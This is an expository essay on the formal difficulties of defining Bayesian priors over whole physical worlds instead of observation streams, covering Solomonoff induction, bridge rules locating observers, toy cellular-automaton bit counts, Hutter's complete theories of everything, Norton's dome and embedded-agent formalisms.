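# Formal obstacles to defining priors over objective physical worlds

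## What a prior over physical worlds would have to do

In Bayesian reasoning, a prior is the set of weights a reasoner gives hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Evidence then raises the weight of the hypotheses that made it likely and lowers the weight of the rest. Most applied researchers pick a prior to suit their problem, but since Ray Solomonoff's papers of 1964, researchers have also studied formal priors meant to cover every hypothesis that can be stated precisely. The best-known of these, the Solomonoff prior, assigns weights to hypotheses about which data follow which in a single stream of observations. A theory in physics instead describes a whole universe from no one's point of view, without mentioning a stream of data or the person reading it. Such a description is a world hypothesis, and it is hard to say how much weight each one should get.

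### Programs, lengths and weights

The simplest way to choose a prior is to give every hypothesis the same weight. If an urn holds either only black balls or only white ones, each possibility gets one half. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that this fails for an infinite list of hypotheses, because each equal weight would have to be zero and the weights would then not add up to one. Some hypotheses must therefore get more weight than others. Solomonoff proposed favoring the simple ones and measuring simplicity by the length of computer programs.

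A program is a finite string of bits that tells a computer what to do. The idealized computer in this field is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal: with the right program, they can imitate any other Turing machine. To measure program length, a theorist picks one universal machine as the reference machine (the choice affects the weights, which causes trouble later). The description complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a number made of a thousand 9s, which a short loop can print, and a random number of the same length, for which no program is much shorter than the digits themselves.

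A program of n bits gets the weight $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Over all bit strings these weights add up to infinity, because there are $2^n$ strings of length n and so each length contributes a total of 1. By Kraft's inequality, the sum is at most 1 if the strings form a prefix code, a set of code words none of which is the beginning of another. For example, the words 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 sum to 1. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down the results as bits, the chance that they begin with a given word of n bits is $2^{-n}$. They can begin with at most one word in the code, so these chances sum to at most 1. This makes $2^{-K(h)}$ a legitimate prior weight for a hypothesis h, as long as the programs form a prefix code.

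The Solomonoff prior gives an observation string x the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

Here U is the reference machine, and the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x, meaning those that would no longer print x if they lost bits from the end. M(x) is also the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its program comes from coin tosses. After seeing x, the reasoner predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x). Mixing all the probability distributions ν that a machine can approximate from below, each with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, gives the same prior up to a constant factor.

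*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) scores a forecaster by summing, over the bits of a sequence, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. On any sequence, the mixture's total exceeds that of any forecaster inside it by at most $-\log w$, where w is that forecaster's starting weight. With weights of the form $2^{-K}$, the excess is at most K bits, however long the sequence runs. However, no algorithm can compute the mixture's forecasts exactly, which Sterkenburg takes to mean that there is no truly universal prediction method. The mixture is still useful as an ideal against which to compare other priors.

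### Hypotheses about observations

Solomonoff's sum includes only programs that print the observer's data, bit for bit. A program that simulated the Milky Way and printed the position of every star would be excluded as soon as its output differed from that data. To stay in, it would also have to single out one observer and convert the state of the matter around that observer into that observer's data, which is what a bridge rule does. A program that simulates no world can also stay in, because only its output counts. As Vanessa Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the laws of physics are a valid hypothesis for a reasoner of this type only when combined with a translation into its own observations. Bensinger (2020), in *Naturalized Induction*, calls such reasoners "Cartesian" because they assume a strict boundary between themselves and their surroundings.

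Kosoy gives two reasons why it matters whether the hypotheses behind forecasts describe worlds, even if the forecasts are good.

Suppose someone throws a towel over a reasoner's camera, so that all the pixels go black. Until then, ordinary physics has predicted the camera's data well. So has a rival hypothesis in which ordinary physics holds until all the pixels go black, after which the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) has a different value. A physicist would reject the rival at once. An observation-based reasoner would consider it only slightly more complex than ordinary physics, because "all pixels black" is a very short description of an event in the data. In terms of particles and fields, the same event is extremely complicated: a particular object on a particular planet has come between a light source and a sensor. A prior over worlds should penalize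 the exception for its complexity in those terms, so that the towel gives the reasoner no reason to doubt physics.

Sterkenburg's bound limits the damage this can do. After a few towels, the rivals' forecasts have failed and they have lost their weight, and the total loss from all such episodes stays below a fixed number of bits. The complaint, though, is about what the reasoner believes before the first towel. Those beliefs matter if one wrong expectation can do serious harm, and they matter in any case to someone who wants the prior to express what Occam's razor means in physics.

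Kosoy's other case concerns theories of origins. People count it in favor of evolution that it explains why there are observers like us, and in favor of cosmology that it explains why there are planets for them to live on. Observation-based hypotheses cannot get this credit. Every program in Solomonoff's sum starts with its full weight and loses it only by printing a wrong bit, so no hypothesis is penalized for failing to account for the observer. Once fossils and genomes appear in the data, a program that simulates evolution may well encode them more briefly than its rivals and so gain an advantage, but the mere existence of an observer still doesn't count as evidence. It could count among world hypotheses, since a world whose laws never produce an observer has no place in it from which anyone could have made the observation.

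### The formula

Two lines of work, one in computer science and one in cosmology, have arrived at nearly the same way of connecting worlds with observations. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, splits a hypothesis into a program q that generates a universe and a program s that extracts one observer's data from it, and prefers the pair with the smallest combined length. For the case with chance in it, he writes the probability of an observation as a sum over universes, each universe's prior probability times the probability of the observation given that universe. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, start from the possibility that a very large universe contains many copies of everything we know about ourselves. To predict what we will see next, they sum over the places where a copy sits, and multiply the probability that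 we are the copy there by the probability of the new observation at that place. If one puts their sum inside Hutter's, the result is

$$P(o) = \sum_{w} P(w) \sum_{a \in w} P(a \mid w)\, P(o \mid w, a)$$

where o is the observation, w a world, and a a place in that world where an observer might be. In words, the probability of an observation is the sum over worlds of the world's weight, times the sum over places in it of the place's weight times the probability of the observation there.

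The world's weight P(w) is the prior in the narrow sense. Defining it requires a collection of mathematical objects that can represent worlds and over which weights can sum to one. It also requires a language in which some of these objects are simpler to describe than others. Hutter uses programs for both purposes and so assumes that the world is computable.

The place's weight, P(a | w), is easy to overlook. Srednicki and Hartle show what goes wrong without it in a model universe that passes through N cycles, each red or blue. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, each with an even chance of containing an observer. One theory makes all the cycles red, another makes only 10 of them red, and we see red. The probability that someone somewhere sees red is above 0.999 on both theories, so if that is all we consider, our observation barely helps us choose between them. If we treat ourselves as equally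 likely to be any of the observers, the probability of seeing red is practically 1 on the first theory and 1 in 100 on the second. If we instead give equal weight only to the observers who see red, the difference vanishes again. Srednicki and Hartle insist that even a complete physical theory, with its initial state and its laws, doesn't determine which weighting is right, so they give the distribution over places a separate prior and test rival distributions against the evidence. Hutter instead penalizes a place by the length of s in bits. Both approaches require someone to decide which places count, and in an infinite world "equally likely" has no meaning without a measure, a rule for assigning sizes to infinite collections.

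The last factor, P(o | w, a), is the probability that an observer at place a in world w would see o. It also requires a bridge rule, because a world hypothesis contains fields, cells or particles but no observations, so a rule must specify which physical states amount to an observer having the data o. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the formalism that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is intended to avoid hand-written bridge rules by searching the world for the reasoner's own program.

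### A world small enough to count

We can put numbers on all this with a toy world of 64 cells arranged in a ring, each either live or dead. At every time step, each cell takes a new state that depends on its own present state and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can be in eight combinations, and a rule gives the middle cell's next state for each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules, called the elementary cellular automata. The world starts with a single live cell and runs for 1,024 steps. An observer records the state of one cell for 100 steps, beginning at a given time.

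| What the description must fix | Number of choices | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 256 | 8 bits |
| Cell that is live at the start | 64 | 6 bits |
| Cell that the observer records | 64 | 6 bits |
| Time at which the record begins | 1,024 | 10 bits |

The world hypothesis thus takes 14 bits, so its weight is $2^{-14}$. The address, the part of the bridge rule that locates the observer in the world, consists of the observer's cell and starting time and takes 6 + 10 = 16 bits. (Some starting times come too late for a full record, so their codewords go unused.) These are lengths in one fixed, simple code, not values of K. K would include the bits needed to define a cellular automaton for the reference machine, and it might be lower for some rules than for others, whereas this code uses 8 bits for every rule.

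Specifying the world and the address takes 30 bits, while writing out the record takes 100. A hypothesis of pure coin tossing gives any particular record the probability $2^{-100}$, so a record that the toy physics can produce favors the toy physics by a factor of at least $2^{70}$. The true factor is larger, because the formula sums over all the ways of getting the record. For example, moving the starting cell and the observer's cell around the ring by the same amount leaves the record unchanged, and the 64 such moves together raise its probability from $2^{-30}$ to $2^{-24}$. The sum adds even more when an uneventful world produces an uneventful record. Under the rule that kills every cell, about 90 percent of all addresses yield a record of 100 dead readings, so the sum over places for that record is about 0.9.

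The towel example has a counterpart here. Suppose the exceptional hypothesis is that the world switches to another rule after ten dead readings in a row on the observer's record. Writing down the number ten takes 4 bits and the new rule 8, so the exception adds about 12. An observation-based program already includes the observer's address in order to print the record, so the exception can refer to that record with no extra bits. A world hypothesis contains no such record, so it must specify the cell and the starting time within the laws of the world, which takes another 16 bits. The reasoner must then specify the observer's address as well. The exception therefore gets a weight smaller by a factor of $2^{16}$, or 65,536, than it does in the observation-based program.

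A simpler exception would make the switch occur wherever any cell stays dead for ten steps. Under any rule that leaves empty regions empty, however, that switch would come almost at once, without waiting for the observer. Activity spreads from the starting cell by at most one cell per step in each direction, so 45 of the 64 cells are dead throughout the first ten readings.

In our own universe, the number of extra bits would be much larger. Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more to pick out the Earth among the Sun's planets, and 33 more to pick out one human being among seven billion. The total is about 111 bits, and specifying which matter in that human being carries the data would take more.

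However, Hutter's scheme allows any program to extract the observations. A program that copies the cell's state until it has given ten dead readings, then reports the opposite, is only a few bits longer than one that always copies faithfully. It leaves the laws of the world unchanged but spoils the observer's forecasts just as badly. So even a prior that properly penalizes worlds for complexity needs some restriction on bridge rules to handle the towel example.

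## What kind of mathematical object a world hypothesis could be

A prior must assign the weight P(w) to some mathematical object. In the toy world, that object was an 8-bit rule together with the position of one live cell, so the bits were easy to count. A theorist could choose other objects to represent whole worlds, and the choice affects both what a hypothesis leaves out and how long its description is.

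| Candidate | What it specifies | What it leaves open | What its description length measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with no designated output | Every step of a computation | Which parts of the machine's memory are the world | The program's text, bookkeeping included |
| Law and initial state | Where the world starts and how one state leads to the next | The outcomes of any chance events | The law plus the starting conditions |
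| Single history | Everything that ever happens | What would have happened in other conditions | The events, in their most compressed form |
| Probability distribution over histories | How likely each history is | Which history is the actual one | The law of chance without its outcomes |
| Structure up to isomorphism | A pattern of relations among elements | Names, positions and other labels | The pattern under its most convenient labeling |

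Two structures are isomorphic if their elements correspond one to one in a way that preserves all the relations among them. For example, a map of the London Underground is isomorphic to the same map with all the stations renamed.

### Finding the world in a program's memory

The simplest option might seem to be to weight programs by length, as before, but to treat each program as a world without requiring it to print anything.

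However, a program's memory contains more than the world. A program for the toy world needs 64 bits for the cells, but it also stores the rule, a step counter and a copy of the old row. It needs the copy because each cell's new state depends on its neighbors' old states. Halfway through an update, the memory holds 32 new cells and 64 old ones, and nothing marks either set as the present state of the world. Another program might simulate the same physics but store only the cells that changed since the last step, so the bits in its memory would be very different.

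Suppose we want to score a machine by how much diamond it creates, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. If our model of the world is a Turing machine, we have to find the carbon atoms in it before we can count them. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, calls this the problem of ontology identification. He considers it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, but he expects the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases, especially if the model uses quantum mechanics.

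We can avoid this search by requiring the program to print the world's history in a fixed format. Kosoy did this in 2014, in a formalism that came before infra-Bayesian physicalism. In that formalism, a program prints an infinite sequence of natural numbers, which stands for the physical universe, and a fixed decoder reads the sequence as, for example, the history of a two-dimensional grid of cells. If a program uses another format, we can append a translator, which adds a fixed number of bits. The choice of decoder therefore changes the weights by at most a constant factor, although the constant may be large.

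This sequence, which represents the physical hypothesis, contains no observation channel. Kosoy's formalism also has a second sequence, for an idealized version of the reasoner's own mind that nothing in the physical world can damage. That mind can have an observation channel, in the form of sensory registers whose contents may change arbitrarily from step to step.

### Counting the same world more than once

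One world can have many descriptions. The toy world's ring looks the same from every cell, so the 64 possible positions of the first live cell all give the same world up to rotation. We used 6 bits to specify one of these positions. If a hypothesis is a structure up to isomorphism, we don't need those bits, and the world takes only 8 bits to describe. We get the same result if we keep all 64 labeled versions and add their weights, since $64 \times 2^{-14} = 2^{-8}$. If we instead count only one description per world, the weight stays at $2^{-14}$.

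This makes no difference to comparisons within the toy world, because every rule gains the same factor of 64. Other duplicates do make a difference. With a single live cell on the ring, only four of the eight combinations of three cells occur: the live cell is in the middle, on the left, on the right, or absent. Any rule that produces a dead cell in all four cases empties the ring at the first step, and the ring then stays empty. The other four combinations never occur, so the rule can assign them any output, and $2^4 = 16$ rules produce exactly the same history. This history gets 1/16 of the whole prior if we add up the duplicates, but no more than any other history if we count each distinct history once.

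Someone who wants to assign prior probabilities to laws could reply that these 16 rules aren't duplicates. They give the same results for everything that actually happens, but would give different results if two live cells were ever close together. Philosophers have long disputed whether laws of nature that differ only in this way make for different worlds, and the prior here depends on the answer.

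With a universal reference machine, the effect is milder. Levin's coding theorem states that the total weight of all programs that print a given finite output is at most a constant factor larger than $2^{-K}$, the weight of the shortest one, so an output with many programs also has a short one. Many rules produce the toy world's empty history because most of each rule is irrelevant to it, and for the same reason a universal machine could print that history with a very short program.

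It would be hard to remove duplicates in any case, since no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs have the same output. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, add them up instead. They give each hypothesis λ the weight

$$w(\lambda) = \sum_{M \text{ produces } \lambda} w(M)$$

where the sum runs over all machines M that produce λ. In Sterkenburg's bound, this sum takes the place of the starting weight, so adding up duplicates can only lower the limit on a forecaster's excess loss.

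Defining worlds as structures up to isomorphism avoids duplicates that differ only in their labels, but it still requires choosing which relations belong to the structure. If the only relation between cells is "next to", a lopsided history is isomorphic to its mirror image and so counts as the same world, but adding the relation "to the left of" makes them different worlds.

### A short law with a long history

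In a deterministic world, a description of the law and initial state is about the same length as the shortest description of the single history. The toy world's history consists of 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 cell states, but the 14 bits for the rule and the starting cell, together with a simulator of fixed length, are enough to reproduce them all.

This changes when the law involves chance. Suppose each cell's new state has a 1 percent probability of being wrong. The law is still short, since it takes the same 14 bits as before plus about 7 to specify the error rate as a whole percentage. But a description of the history now has to list the errors. The most efficient code for them uses about 0.081 bits per cell per step, or roughly 5,300 bits in total.

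So a probability distribution over histories gets a weight of about $2^{-21}$ here, while a typical single history gets about $2^{-5,321}$. This difference doesn't matter much for forecasting, because the distribution itself gives a typical history a probability of about $2^{-5,300}$, and multiplying this by the distribution's weight yields $2^{-5,321}$ again. Meulemans and colleagues take the general result behind this match from the standard textbook on the subject. The distributions that an algorithm can approximate from below are exactly those that a machine can produce by reading fair coin tosses. The tosses record the chance outcomes, and counting one bit for each toss has the same effect on the weight as halving the probability for each toss.

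For other purposes, the choice matters a great deal. A prior over single histories makes every typical noisy history far less probable than the noiseless one, even though the noisy histories together may deserve considerable weight. It also includes no hypothesis in which the errors were due to chance. If the toy world ran forever, a typical noisy history would contain infinitely many unpredictable errors, so no finite program could print it and its weight would be zero. A prior over single histories therefore cannot represent an infinite world governed by chance, while a prior over distributions can, using about 21 bits.

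### Quantum states

A quantum state gives each configuration of a system a complex number, called an amplitude, and the squared size of the amplitude is the probability of finding that configuration in a measurement. The state itself isn't a probability distribution, so a distribution over histories may not be the right object for quantum mechanics, even though the theory involves chance.

Squaring amplitudes to get probabilities loses information that affects how a system evolves. Suppose a system has two configurations, 0 and 1. One time step turns configuration 0 into a state with amplitudes $1/\sqrt{2}$ for 0 and $1/\sqrt{2}$ for 1, and turns configuration 1 into a state with amplitudes $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$. A measurement after one step would give 0 or 1 with equal probability, whichever configuration the system started in. If no measurement is made, a second step returns the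 system to its original configuration with certainty. The two intermediate states give the same probabilities but evolve differently because the amplitude for 1 has a different sign in each.

We also can't repair this by giving each whole history a probability equal to its squared amplitude. If the system starts at 0, it could reach 1 after two steps by way of 0 or by way of 1. These two paths have amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2, so the probability of ending at 1 would be 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. In quantum mechanics, we add the amplitudes before squaring, which gives a probability of zero, and experiments confirm this.

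Physicists can add to the theory to get a definite history. Bohmian mechanics, for instance, adds particles with definite positions at all times, so it provides a distribution over histories. In the many-worlds interpretation, the quantum state is the world, so a hypothesis is again a law with an initial state. This hypothesis could be very short, but it doesn't list the events that happened, so a bridge rule would have to locate observers among the amplitudes and determine how much weight each gets.

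### Possibilities without probabilities

Some physical theories may not provide probabilities at all. Norton (2010), in *There are no universal rules for induction*, argues that physics contains systems that are indeterministic but not probabilistic, and that Bayesians "cannot responsibly analyze" them. His best-known example is a point mass at rest on top of a dome. He chose the dome's shape so that Newton's second law becomes, in suitable units,

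$$\frac{d^2 r}{dt^2} = \sqrt{r}$$

where r is the distance from the top along the surface. One solution is that r stays at zero forever. But for any time T, there is also a solution in which the mass rests until T and then slides off, with

$$r(t) = \frac{(t-T)^4}{144} \quad \text{for } t \geq T$$

The second derivative and the square root of this expression are both $(t-T)^2/12$, so the equation holds. The mass can therefore start to move at any time and in any direction without a push. Newton's laws allow all these futures and don't make any of them more likely than the others.

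Any probability distribution a Bayesian chose for the time of departure would add a fact that isn't in the physics. One-second intervals can't all be equally likely to contain the departure, because there are infinitely many of them. An exponential distribution, as in radioactive decay, would need a decay rate, and Newton's laws don't provide one. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, notes that the model doesn't even narrow the choice to a smaller set of distributions.

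Philosophers have argued about whether the dome properly belongs to Newtonian physics, but it isn't the only example of an indeterministic system. Norton's chapter *Indeterministic Physical Systems* describes indeterminism as generic among systems with infinitely many degrees of freedom, and illustrates it with an infinite cascade of dominoes. If there is no first domino, each one can fall because its neighbor fell, yet nothing determines whether or when the cascade happens.

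A prior can still give a weight to the dome's law as a whole, but it is hard to say what the hypothesis should contain. One reply to Norton is to use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, an approach known as Knightian uncertainty. For the dome, the set would contain all distributions over the allowed futures. Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses sets of distributions in its hypotheses, so it can represent such a world.

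Using a set of probabilities represents the dome without inventing a decay rate, but makes it harder to learn from evidence. Suppose the mass leaves during the tenth second. A rival theory with a decay rate of 5 percent per second gave this a probability of about 3 percent. Under the dome hypothesis, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine which theory has gained support. If we use the highest probability in the set, the dome hypothesis fits every possible departure time perfectly, but if we use the lowest, every departure time refutes it. Norton is right to the extent that we need an extra rule to settle this, and the probability calculus doesn't supply one.

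He himself holds that local facts, not universal rules, justify inductive inferences. The dome may be a problem for this view too. Peden reports that Richard Dawid adapted the example to produce inductions that seem reasonable although no local fact appears to support them.

### Whether the observation channel really goes away

Several researchers have proposed hypotheses for artificial reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. In the usual setup, an environment is a function that takes the agent's actions and returns observations. Soares describes a game that doesn't fit this setup. A box contains ten prizes. An agent can take one, or try to get all ten by cracking the box open, which requires a very long computation. But the box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The outcome depends on how much the agent computes as well as on its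 final action, so no function of its actions alone can represent the game.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go furthest in removing the channel. They first move the agent's program and memory into the environment. At each step, the agent proposes a new version of itself and the environment determines what the new version actually is. Since the environment can write anything into the agent's memory, including what the agent sees, a separate observation is no longer necessary. They then let the environment run the agent's program as well. This leaves a single distribution

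$$\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_{t-1})$$

which gives the probability of the agent's next state $\pi_t$ from its earlier states. Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with a cellular automaton in which the agent begins as a square block of cells. As the world runs, the boundary of the block may blur, and the agent may drift away from its original cells.

Orseau and Ring's formalism has no channel, but they acknowledge that $\pi_t$ is then better understood as a window onto some part of the environment. If the window covers only the agent's memory, ρ is again a distribution over a stream of data, and a change in the laws of physics that begins when a towel covers the camera again takes few bits to describe. If the window covers the whole environment, which they allow, ρ becomes a distribution over world histories. They don't derive a particular ρ, but suggest a universal mixture like Solomonoff's,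 biased by everything we already know. Soares objects that if we must supply a ρ that already describes our beliefs about the environment, we learn little from the proposal about how to arrive at those beliefs.

Soares asks which set of "possible realities" is certain to include ours, but he doesn't propose a hypothesis object himself. The set of all Turing machines might be enough, since the Standard Model of particle physics seems computable to any finite precision. But scientists once believed the world was Newtonian, and he doesn't want an ideal reasoner to depend on the physics of its day.

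The set should also include worlds that contain the reasoner, which is hard to arrange. Suppose a reasoner considers only machines that have programs below a certain length and take at most t steps per turn. To run all of them, the reasoner needs more than t steps per turn. Any world that contains this reasoner must also take more than t steps per turn, so it is missing from the reasoner's list. The reasoner therefore gives its own existence a probability of zero, as Soares points out.

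Meulemans and colleagues address this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of machines, including machines that consult the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. For example, a machine could query whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers with a coin toss, the probability is exactly one half, and there is no contradiction. With these machines as hypotheses, a reasoner can consider universes that contain the reasoner itself. The construction isn't computable, and it requires all agents to share one oracle.

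Meulemans and colleagues call their hypotheses "universes", and each one covers the agent as well as its environment. But mathematically, a universe is a distribution over one particular agent's actions and percepts, so it leaves out the private histories of any other agents. Two very different physical worlds therefore count as the same universe if they give this agent the same probabilities, and their weights are added together. There is still an observation channel, which now carries the agent's actions as well. Meulemans and colleagues also note that the agent's predictions depend on how one encodes actions and percepts as bits.

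### Worlds with no events in common

One mathematical reason to keep the channel is that a Bayesian can compare hypotheses only on events that all of them cover. Observation-based hypotheses all assign probabilities to the same bit strings, but world hypotheses may have no events in common. For example, "Cell 12 is live at step 40" has a definite probability in the toy world but is meaningless in a world of Newtonian particles, which has no cells or steps.

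We could still collect the states of all possible worlds in one set, label each state with the hypothesis it belongs to, and distribute weights over the set so that they add up to one. This gives us a prior, but every event described in terms of cells belongs to the hypotheses with cells, and likewise for particles, so no such event could be evidence for one kind of world against the other.

The hypotheses therefore need something in common besides their physics. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel let the physical states differ between hypotheses and use computations as the shared part. It is more common to use observations instead. Each kind of world then needs its own bridge rule, so that cells in one world and particles in another can both account for the same data.

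## Tying a world to what an observer sees

A bridge rule has two parts. The address locates the observer in the world, and the translation maps physical states at that place to observations. In the toy world, the address might be cell 12 from step 300 onward, and the translation might map a live cell to a 1.

A translation can be very short. Bensinger imagines an artificial reasoner that examines its own transistors under a microscope and finds that each has either a positive or a negative voltage. It then only has to work out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data. It can't skip this step, because nothing in the data identifies them as voltages. A person likewise learns nothing about neurons or atoms from seeing red.

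A designer could give the reasoner a single fixed bridge rule. Bensinger objects that no designer knows for certain how the reasoner's data arise from physics, and that the right rule may change when the hardware does. A reasoner that assumes its data will always arrive through a certain camera also can't consider that it might fall into a volcano and receive no more data. Bridge rules therefore have to be hypotheses too, so they need prior weights.

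### Simple physics or a simple bridge

Bensinger illustrates the difficulty with Cai, an imaginary reasoner that receives colors in groups of four. The groups so far are CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta. Cai supposes that it is the middle cell of a 3 × 3 grid of black, white and gray cells, and that each group shows the cells to its south, west, north and east, in that order. Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit these observations.

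Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which black cells look cyan, white cells look yellow and gray cells look magenta. Its physics is more complicated. Neighboring gray and white cells swap shades, except that a white cell with a white cell on one side and a gray cell on the opposite side turns black. A black cell between two white cells turns white, unless it touches a third white cell.

In hypothesis B, neighboring gray and white cells swap shades and nothing else changes. However, the bridge has an exception for a gray cell to the north, which looks cyan instead of magenta.

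We can check both hypotheses by hand. The grid starts with a gray cell to the east, a black bottom row, a black cell for Cai and white cells everywhere else. In a swap, every gray cell touching a white one turns white, and every white cell touching a gray one turns gray. Both hypotheses then produce all four groups. For the fifth group, A predicts CYCM and B predicts CMCM, so the next observation will count against at least one of them. Until then, Cai's expectations depend entirely on the prior.

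Suppose we measure the complexity of each hypothesis with a simple code. The exception in B's bridge specifies one of four directions, one of three shades and one of two wrong colors. That makes 24 possibilities, or about 4.6 bits. Each of A's two additional laws specifies the shade of the cell that changes (3 options), the shades on opposite sides of it (6) and its new shade (2). That makes 36 possibilities, or 5.2 bits per law, and the clause about a third white cell adds 1.6 bits. The extra physics in A therefore takes about 12 bits. If all bits count equally, B gets about 160 times as much weight as A. If each bit in the bridge counts three times, B's exception counts as 13.8 bits and A gets more weight than B.

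So we need a rule for trading complexity in the physics against complexity in the bridge. Bensinger considers both extremes. If we ignored the bridge's complexity, we could claim that the universe is a single apricot and connect each of its atoms to some elaborate experience by a separate rule. If we insisted on the simplest possible bridge, we would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like our own mental states.

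B's exception may not even belong in the bridge. Cai's reasoning is too complicated to take place in a single cell, so a more realistic hypothesis would give Cai sensors and a memory made of many smaller parts. A physical fault in the north sensor could then make Cai mistake gray for black, and the bridge would only have to connect the states of Cai's memory with colors. The exception would still take bits to describe, but those bits would be part of the physics instead of the bridge.

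### Adding up the bits

The simplest trading rule is to count all bits equally and add them up. The toy world's law and start took 14 bits and the address took 16, and the translation adds more. A translation that only specifies whether a live cell counts as a 1 or a 0 takes 1 bit. A more flexible translation could make each reading depend on the observer's cell and its two neighbors, which would take 8 bits because there are $2^8$ possible tables. The translation could also specify, separately for each of the 100 steps, whether to flip the reading. Such a translation can produce any record from any world, including one in which every cell is dead.

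| Hypothesis | World | Address | Translation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy physics, one cell read directly | 14 | 16 | 1 | 31 |
| Toy physics, reading depends on three cells | 14 | 16 | 8 | 38 |
| Dead world, separate choice for each reading | 14 | 16 | 100 | 130 |
| Counting world, with a program of c bits | c | about 100 | 1 | about 101 + c |
| No world, record written out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

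Descriptions of 38 bits can produce at most $2^{38}$ of the $2^{100}$ possible records. If the record came from coin tosses, the probability that at least one of these descriptions would fit it is at most $2^{-62}$, so finding one that fits is strong evidence that the record is related to the toy physics. Fitting the record with the dead world is no evidence, because we can choose flips to fit any record.

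The counting world in the table is Hutter's All-a-Carte model. It consists of the binary numbers written one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, giving 11011100101... A very short program can print this sequence. Every finite string of bits occurs somewhere in it. For instance, 0010 begins at the seventh digit. The sequence therefore contains every possible record of every possible observer, along with a complete history of our universe, if that history is finite and we encode it in bits.

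For nearly all 100-bit records, a number giving the record's position in the sequence takes at least 90 bits. The first $2^{90}$ digits have only $2^{90}$ places where a record could start, so at most one in 1,024 of the possible records begins there. We can always find a record by putting a 1 in front of it and going to that number in the sequence, but that number already contains the whole record. Hutter likewise argues that to locate a snapshot of our whole universe in the sequence, we have to specify the whole snapshot.

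Adding up the lengths rules out explanations in which the address or the translation contains as much information as the data, but it doesn't determine how to divide an explanation into a world and a bridge. For any program q that generates a world and any program s that extracts an observer's data from it, a single program that runs q, applies s and prints the result is about as long as q and s together. We could call this program the world and add a bridge that just copies its output. The total length would change only by a constant, but the "world" would now be one observer's stream of data.

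Hutter suggests that a nontrivial q in the shortest pair might be evidence for an objective reality. This evidence is weak, because moving all of q into s leaves a trivial world and again changes the total only by a constant. Which division is shorter therefore depends on details of the reference machine, which have nothing to do with whether an objective world exists.

### Theories of everything with the observer included

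Hutter designed this scheme to compare theories in physics. Let $o_{1:t}$ be everything an observer has recorded up to time t, and let $o^{sq}_{1:t}$ be the record that s extracts from the universe generated by q. His selection rule is

$$(q^*, s^*) = \arg\min_{q,s}\,\{\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s) : o^{sq}_{1:t} = o_{1:t}\}$$

We take the shortest pair (q, s) that reproduces all the data so far, then keep running it to get forecasts. Hutter uses a video camera as the observer to avoid modeling a human. The program s contains the camera's position and orientation and what it can detect. He calls q a theory of everything, and the pair a complete theory of everything.

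The theories Hutter compares include the Standard Model of particle physics, string theory, a multiverse containing every computable universe, and the counting world. Judged only by the length of q, the counting world ranks first, followed by the multiverse. Hutter guesses that a program for the Standard Model with gravity would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. String theory is more elegant, but its program must also specify how the extra dimensions fold up, so he expects it to be about as long.

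Including s reverses the order. The Standard Model and string theory need only a short address for the observer. In the multiverse, the address must also specify which universe the observer is in, which takes as many bits as an ordinary theory of that universe. The multiverse theory is therefore longer in total than the best ordinary theory, though only by a constant. The counting world comes last because its address contains the whole history of the universe. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) calls this method "Hutter Observer Localization" and presents it as a solution to the lack of predictive power in multiverse theories.

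Hutter also applies the rule to the old dispute about whether the Sun or the Earth is at the center, using all the astronomical tables available in 1600 as data. The geocentric model describes the planets more or less as they appear from Earth, so its bridge is simple. The heliocentric model has simpler physics, but its bridge has to convert positions around the Sun into positions in our sky. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would win exactly when

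$$\text{Length}(q_G) - \text{Length}(q_H) > \text{Length}(s_H) - \text{Length}(s_G)$$

where G stands for geocentric and H for heliocentric. This is the same trade as in Cai's case, with the heliocentric model in the role of hypothesis B. Neither model is perfect, so Hutter adds the length of a table that corrects each model's errors. The heliocentric model needs fewer corrections, which he thinks settles the matter. For theories that involve chance, $-\log_2 P(o_{1:t})$ takes the place of the table.

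### Whether the bridge costs too much

Kosoy and Appel object that the bridge rule for a realistic observer probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. Occam's razor appeals to physicists because the laws seem simple, but if every hypothesis must include a bridge rule longer than its laws, most of the prior's complexity penalty comes from the bridge rule. They add that a reasoner using this prior would initially think it about as likely to be a random clump of dust as a robot, because the bridge rules for the two take about the same number of bits.

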